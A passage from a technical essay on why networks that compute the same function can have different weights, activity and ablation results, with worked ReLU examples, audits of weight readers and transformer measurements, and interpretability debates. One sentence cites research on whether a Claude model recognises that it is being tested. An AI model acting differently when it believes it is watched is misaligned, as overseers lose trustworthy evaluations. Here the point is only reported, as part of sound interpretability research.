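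The same problem affects the u-network once it has a spare neuron:

2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + 2) + 1 = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−u − 2) − 1.

Both sides equal 1 at u = −3 and 2 at u = 3. After rescaling, the smallest sum for each is about 10.6. But on the right-hand side, no neuron responds to more than one of the four XOR inputs, so every entry for a pair of different inputs is zero. Penalising the output constant does not distinguish the two networks, because the constant is 1 in one and −1 in the other.

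Theiss and colleagues check that all six XOR solutions meet their conditions with the output constant held fixed. If the constant is free, the same argument guarantees a unique matrix when the input weight vectors of the essential breaklines, without their biases, are linearly independent. The most common solution in each family meets this stricter condition because it has only one breakline. The other four do not, because their two breaklines are parallel.

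Theiss and colleagues also analyse a rule that minimises squared hidden activity plus squared output weights. This rule can distinguish reversed networks, because their hidden neurons respond differently to the data. For the valley with inputs −1, 0.5 and 2, the smallest sum is 4 for the version that is silent on the valley floor and about 8.2 for the other. But no smallest sum exists if a neuron outputs zero on all the data, as ReLU(x − 2) does on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, because one can then shrink the neuron's output weight indefinitely by scaling up its input weights.

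### Linear networks and larger ones

The smallest-weight theorem extends a result from *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) about networks with a hidden layer but no ReLU. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q.

A linear network that returns its two inputs unchanged can have hidden neurons with values 10x₁ and 0.1x₂ and output weights of 0.1 and 10. Its similarity matrix then depends almost entirely on x₁, and its squared weights sum to 200.02. The smallest possible sum with two hidden neurons is 4, which the network reaches if W₁ is a rotation or reflection. All networks with this minimum sum have the same similarity matrix, because rotations and reflections preserve inner products.

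Braun and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solutions of such a linear network always share one matrix, without requiring a condition like linear independence. These solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden activity. Solutions of a ReLU network can also differ in which side of a unit is active, which changes the responses in a way that no rotation can reproduce.

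They also give a reason why a network might favour one of the restricted solutions. If small random errors disturb the weights, the solutions with the lowest expected loss are those that minimise hidden activity plus output weights, and these solutions also share one matrix. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect.

Theiss and colleagues trained only the two-neuron networks, but Braun and colleagues tested a larger ReLU network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, on images of handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. This preserved the predictions but not necessarily the exact function. In a separate test, they used only changes that preserve the function exactly, and the resulting similarity matrix no longer reflected the task.

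They then added noise to the weights of networks trained from eight random starts. Networks with rescaled neurons, duplicated neurons, or extra neurons with zero output weight lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplicated neurons did the least harm, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

The XOR networks are weak evidence about what large models do in practice. Each correlation is computed from only six numbers, so a single neuron can dominate it. Training produced the split into two families, but we built the network with ReLU(3s + 6) by hand, and weight decay would shrink a neuron like that towards zero. The theorems about spare neurons apply to shallow networks of any width, but they establish only which networks exist, without showing which ones training finds. They also don't cover the further ambiguities of deeper networks.

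Experiments on larger models suggest that training a network toward parts of this range can worsen its performance. *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* reports on more than 60 large vision models trained to make their hidden activity more or less similar to a reference, such as a pretrained network or brain responses. Models trained to minimise the similarity performed worse at their task. This is compatible with the theorems, which guarantee the full range only for networks with enough spare neurons. For 1,000 affinely independent images, 499,499 spare neurons guarantee that every possible correlation can be reached.

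## What equivalent weights mean for interpreting a network

Networks that compute the same function can differ in their weights and hidden activity. They can also give different results under *ablation*, which means removing a neuron and observing the output. Ablation is therefore not necessarily safer evidence than weights or hidden activity, even though it involves running the network.

Take the two versions of the valley, the silent ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the active ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, and delete the neuron with its breakline at 0 from each. The results are ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) − 1, which differ by exactly x:

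| x | Valley | Silent version after deletion | Active version after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Deleting the neuron removes the bend at 0 and leaves the bend at 1 in both versions. In the silent version, the deletion changes the outputs only for negative x, so the neuron appears to handle negative inputs. In the active version, it changes the outputs only for positive x, so the neuron appears to handle positive inputs.

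The neuron's apparent importance also differs between the two versions. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 2, setting the neuron to zero produces a mean squared change in the output of 1/9 in the silent version and 8/9 in the active one. Some researchers instead replace a neuron's value with its average, which reduces these figures to 1/12 and 4/9, respectively. The neuron still looks more than five times as important in the active version.

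We can remove the bend from the function itself, in a way that doesn't depend on the version. The valley equals ½|x| + ½|x − 1| − ½, and dropping the first term leaves ½|x − 1| − ½, the average of the two ablated networks. Deleting a neuron from either network does not give this result. If we delete a whole reversible set instead, the result depends less on the version. Without both of the set's neurons, the silent version outputs 0 and the active version outputs −1, so the two differ only by a constant.

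Spare neurons add to the problem, because the effect of deleting one can depend on a parameter that has no influence on the function. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − r) − ReLU(r − x₂) + r computes ReLU(x₁) + x₂ for every r. For any positive r, deleting the neuron with output weight −1 raises the output at x₂ = 0 by r, so the effect can be arbitrarily large.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that an ablation is evidence that a particular change to a network's internals alters its behaviour on the inputs tested. It does not establish that the altered part is *the* mechanism, since other parts might produce the same behaviour. For the silent valley, we may conclude that removing this neuron from this network lowers the output for negative x, but not that the function needs a neuron that responds to negative x.

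### When the function fixes a reading

Whether a way of reading weights is valid depends on which equivalent networks we allow. The table's middle column compares networks that have exactly one neuron on each breakline of the function and no other neurons. The right-hand column allows additional neurons.

| Reading | One neuron per breakline | With spare neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an input or output weight | Not fixed | Not fixed |
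| Hidden bias | Size not fixed; sign fixed if the active side is | Not fixed |
| Input direction | Fixed, except that a neuron in a reversible set may point the opposite way | Each bend still needs a neuron pointing along its normal, one way or the other; spare neurons can point anywhere |
| Output sign | Fixed | Not fixed, but at least one neuron on each bend has the sign of the kink |
| Number of neurons | Fixed | Only the minimum is fixed |
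| Breakline position | Fixed | Fixed if the total kink there is not zero |
| Total kink at a breakline | Fixed | Fixed |

Comparing two neurons' kinks is better than comparing the sizes of their weights, but a kink is still a poor measure of importance because it doesn't reflect how far the data extend past the breakline. For x between 0 and 10, ReLU(x − 1) has a kink of 1 and contributes up to 9, while 5·ReLU(x − 9) has a kink of 5 and contributes at most 5.

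With one input, a neuron's threshold is −b/w, although people tend to read the *bias* itself as the threshold. The sign of the bias shows whether the neuron is active when all the inputs are zero, so a negative bias suggests a neuron that is silent by default. But this sign can differ between networks that compute the same function. The neuron with its breakline at 1 has bias −1 in the silent valley and 1 in the active one.

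For the *input direction*, the function fixes which inputs matter to a bend and in what proportions. Whether the neuron detects high or low values of them is less secure. With two spare neurons, the active side is never fixed, even for a single bend:

ReLU(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − r) − ReLU(r − x) + r.

At x = 2 with r = 1, the right side is 0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The function can therefore determine a neuron's active side only if the number of neurons is limited.

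Reversing a neuron does not change its *output sign*, but that sign shows only which way the graph bends. The neuron at 0 has a positive output weight in both versions of the valley, but it raises the output for negative x in one and for positive x in the other.

A function determines its breaklines and the smallest network that can compute it, but not how many neurons a given network uses. For example, a trained network with 200 neurons may compute a function with only two bends, and the other 198 neurons are not evidence that it has learned finer structure.

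### Models that read other networks' weights

These ambiguities would matter little if people who read weights ignored the arbitrary parts. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated readers ignore them. They trained 480 shallow ReLU networks with 32 hidden neurons on six kinds of shape, and 1,000 with 64 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. Each network is a neural field, which stores a picture as a function whose two inputs give a position in a square and whose output gives the brightness there.

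A reader is another model that receives a network's weights and has to name the shape or digit. After recording its answer, Cha and colleagues reordered the neurons and rescaled each one by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16. The picture stayed the same, apart from rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵. The accuracy of five readers, in percent, was:

| What the reader uses | Shapes, original weights | Shapes, changed weights | Digits, original weights | Digits, changed weights |
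|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 11.5 |
| Neurons as an unordered set | 96.7 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |
| Summary statistics after normalising scale | 97.5 | 97.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Unordered set after normalising scale | 95.0 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| The network's outputs at 81 positions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time for shapes and 10% for digits. The reader of summary statistics went from right to wrong on 87 of the 120 test shapes, and never from wrong to right. The unordered-set reader ignores the order of the neurons by design, so the collapse in its accuracy comes from scale alone.

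Normalising (rescaling each neuron until (w, b) has length 1) stopped the changes from affecting the readers' predictions and barely reduced their accuracy. So the weights did contain information about the picture, but the original readers had mixed it with information about scale. Training the unordered-set reader on randomly changed copies helped less, and 38% of its predictions on digits still changed.

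A reader that is unaffected by these changes can still be inaccurate. When Cha and colleagues normalised and sorted the neurons and gave a reader the resulting list of numbers, it recognised only 71.7% of the shapes. In a separate experiment, a digit reader given a complete normalised description of each network's hidden activity, together with the output weights and constant, reached 38.7% accuracy. Computing the network's outputs from those same numbers first, and giving the reader the outputs instead, raised accuracy to 81.5%. The original numbers therefore contained the necessary information, but the reader hadn't learned to combine them.

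The audit shows dependence on scale under large, artificial changes, but ordinary training may not vary the scales that much between networks. However, it tested only reordering and rescaling. The pictures occupy a bounded square, where always-active neurons make further reversals possible. A reader that normalises scale could still fail on a reversed network.

Cha and colleagues also gave printed weights to two language models, Astra and Sol, and asked each about 60 shape networks, three times with the original weights and three times with the changed weights. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for Astra and from 86.7% to 79.4% for Sol. But repeated answers about identical weights also differed, in 13.3% of cases for Astra and 16.7% for Sol. Answers about the original and changed weights differed only slightly more often, in 15.7% and 20.9% of cases. A test for any change in the distribution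 of answers was inconclusive, so the language-model result is much weaker evidence than the collapse of the trained readers.

### A count that depends on the coordinates

Measurements of hidden activity can have the same defect in language models. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes a list of hidden numbers from layer to layer. One can often rotate this list and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same. (A ReLU layer does not allow rotations, because ReLU acts on each number separately.)

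*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examines parallel analysis, which estimates how many directions in the hidden activity vary more than chance would produce. The method calculates the variance along each principal direction, then shuffles each coordinate's values independently across the words of a text and repeats the calculation. It counts the leading directions whose variance exceeds what shuffling usually produces.

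Rotating the hidden activity can change the count, even with only two coordinates. Suppose the activity for successive words is (t, 0), with t varying from word to word. Shuffling the first coordinate only reorders its values, so the largest variance stays the same and the count is zero. If we rotate the activity by 45 degrees, both coordinates equal t/√2. The variance along the main direction is unchanged, but shuffling the two coordinates separately removes most of the correlation between them and roughly halves the largest variance. With enough words, the count becomes one.

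Karasan tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on three question-answering data sets. The count was part of a score used to decide whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Five rotations per model on each data set gave 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of texts and the decision for 26%. The count typically changed by only about 2, from a median of 39.

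Karasan tested whether random shuffling could have caused some of this by rerunning the method on four of the models with new shuffles and no rotation. None of the 1,200 decisions changed. Another check omitted a step that standardises each coordinate. In that check, the rotation provably left the observed variances unchanged, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

Two alternative scores, built from inner products of the activity, stayed the same to within 10⁻⁷. They also separated texts with and without the evidence about as well as the original score. The better one ranked a text with the evidence above a text without it about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the original. Removing the dependence on coordinates therefore did not measurably worsen the separation in these small models. Inner products would be unreliable in a ReLU layer, though, because rescaling a neuron changes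 them, so the right measurement depends on which weight changes preserve the function in a given architecture.

### Ambiguity that remains when we know the weights

The audits of Cha and Karasan compare different settings of the weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a different ambiguity remains even when we study only one trained network. They fixed the weights and asked how many explanations of the computation pass the usual tests.

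The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR. It is small enough for a computer to try every *circuit*, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they searched for ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found about 536 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

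They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. To test a candidate set of neurons, they ran the network on one input, replaced those neurons' values with their values from another input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign neurons to the algorithms' steps.

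Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden-layer width rose from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Similarly, a second output in a shallow network can rule out a reversal.

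Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one listed circuit, a neuron receives a NAND signal, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and a NOR signal, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Méloux and colleagues' search labels the neuron either as the OR of the two signals or as a copy of the NAND signal. These labels differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. A researcher could tell them apart by forcing the signals to those values, but on ordinary inputs they describe the same behaviour. Many of the 85 circuits, however, use different neurons, which is a more serious difference because it concerns where the computation takes place.

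Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues applied it to the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. A related study, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Putting the weights in a standard form, such as by normalising and sorting the neurons, does not reduce this kind of ambiguity, because it arises even with a single setting of the weights. A more demanding test can help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria at once. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since a quite different explanation may need only one more neuron.

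### What are the weights evidence of?

Karasan's rule is that a measurement can describe a model's function only if it has the same value in every equivalent version of the model. The reasoning is that switching between these versions leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged, so any change in the measurement must come from the choice of weights. For the valley, "the slope rises by 1 at x = 0" meets this rule, but "a neuron detects negative x" does not because it is true of only some versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly traces many failures of interpretability methods to non-identifiability. It recommends showing the whole class of equivalent explanations instead of reporting one arbitrary member.

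The rule is only a minimum requirement, since a reader that always answers "circle" would satisfy it. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) go further and propose defining interpretability itself by four symmetries. One requires that a person who translates an input into familiar concepts and predicts the output from those gets the same answer as someone who runs the model and translates its output. These symmetries concern the fit between a model and its user more than changes of weights. Joshi and colleagues reply that Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure, and that preferring structure people find natural could hide other structure that affects behaviour.

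The opposing view starts from the fact that a computer runs a particular set of weights. Two equivalent networks give the same outputs today, but they can respond differently to damage, editing and further training. Suppose we give both versions of the valley one new training example, with target 1 at x = 0.5, and take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with step size 0.1. In the silent version neither neuron is active there, so only the output constant changes, and the whole graph rises by 0.1. In the active version all seven parameters change:

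| x | Before the step | Silent version after | Active version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.51 |

The same example has now produced two different functions. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning therefore requires knowing the network's specific weights, which the list of breaklines and kinks does not determine.

Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) take this side in practice in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*. They trained a model to predict, from architecture and weights alone, how similar the hidden activity of two networks would be. Their method treats networks that differ only in the order of their neurons as equivalent, but not all networks that compute the same function, because some rescalings alter the hidden activity they want to predict. Braun and colleagues also support this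 view with their finding that equivalent networks differ in how well they withstand noise in the weights.

Joshi and colleagues do not deny that differences between equivalent networks are real. They compare them to the difference between two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For the valley, an ablation reveals the difference. A researcher should therefore say which interventions an explanation covers and which alternatives those interventions leave open.

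Published work often leaves this unclear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They call the study a pilot, and the estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked in 30 papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim would follow, and found none. They coded the papers only from details such as the title and abstract, so they could have missed such sections in the full texts. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten hand-picked papers and also found no such section, although six of the papers discussed some assumptions.

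A third group cares less about finding the one correct explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its interpretability team moved from attempting complete reverse-engineering to working on problems where it can measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the eventual goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this move with work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. Adding a direction to the hidden activity worked better there than more complex methods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network may have several good decompositions, each suited to a different purpose, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one.

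Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if explanations that fail on the real goal would also fail on the proxy. For example, they cite edits to language models that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

Shallow networks suggest a further difficulty for the pragmatic view, because a pragmatist still has to decide whether an explanation concerns the function or a particular network. The breaklines, kinks and affine remainder are enough for prediction, so the choice between equivalent settings doesn't matter for that purpose, but it can matter a great deal for control. For example, deleting the neuron at 0 to make the output zero for negative x works in the silent valley but not in the active one.

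### A procedure for a shallow network

Suppose a trained network with one input computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(1 − x) + 0.5·ReLU(x + 5) − 3.5,

and the data lie between −2 and 3. Read directly, the weights suggest four detectors, one of which lowers the output. The following steps separate what the function supports from what it leaves open.

1. **Merge duplicates.** First remove neurons that contribute nothing or only a constant, adjusting the output constant to match. Then merge copies. Here 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x), so the neuron that lowers the output disappears. Opposite pairs are not duplicates and should stay separate.

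2. **Compute the kinks.** Add up the neurons' kinks on each breakline. The example has kinks of 1 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = −5. If a total is zero, the function does not bend there, and the position of that breakline means nothing.

3. **Check for reversible sets.** The products v·w are 1, −1 and 0.5 for the neurons at 0, 1 and −5. The first two cancel, so those neurons can face either way as long as both turn together. No cancelling set includes the neuron at −5. In a trained network, near-cancellation counts too. A wide network has too many sets to check one by one. Unless its input weight vectors are linearly independent, it is safer to treat the active sides as open.

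4. **Check which breaklines the data reach.** The breakline at −5 lies outside the data, where its neuron only adds the straight line 0.5x + 2.5. The data therefore give no reason to think that anything happens at −5. This neuron can also absorb a change of slope, which lets us reverse the neuron at 0 alone:

   ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x) + 1.5·ReLU(x + 5) − 8.5.

Both networks give 1 at x = −2 and 3.5 at x = 3. An always-active neuron can thus leave the active sides undetermined even when the check for reversible sets seemed to settle them, so we can draw final conclusions about active sides only after this step. With a finite sample, the spacing of the points also limits how precisely we can locate a breakline.

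5. **Interpret.** Over the data, the slope is −0.5 below 0, 0.5 between 0 and 1, and 1.5 above 1. Every network that matches f throughout this range has those slopes and those two bends. Whether a neuron detects positive or negative x is a question about the particular network, and an ablation can answer it. Deleting the merged neuron at 0 from the original network lowers the output by x for positive x. Deleting the neuron at 0 from the network in step 4 changes the output only for negative x.
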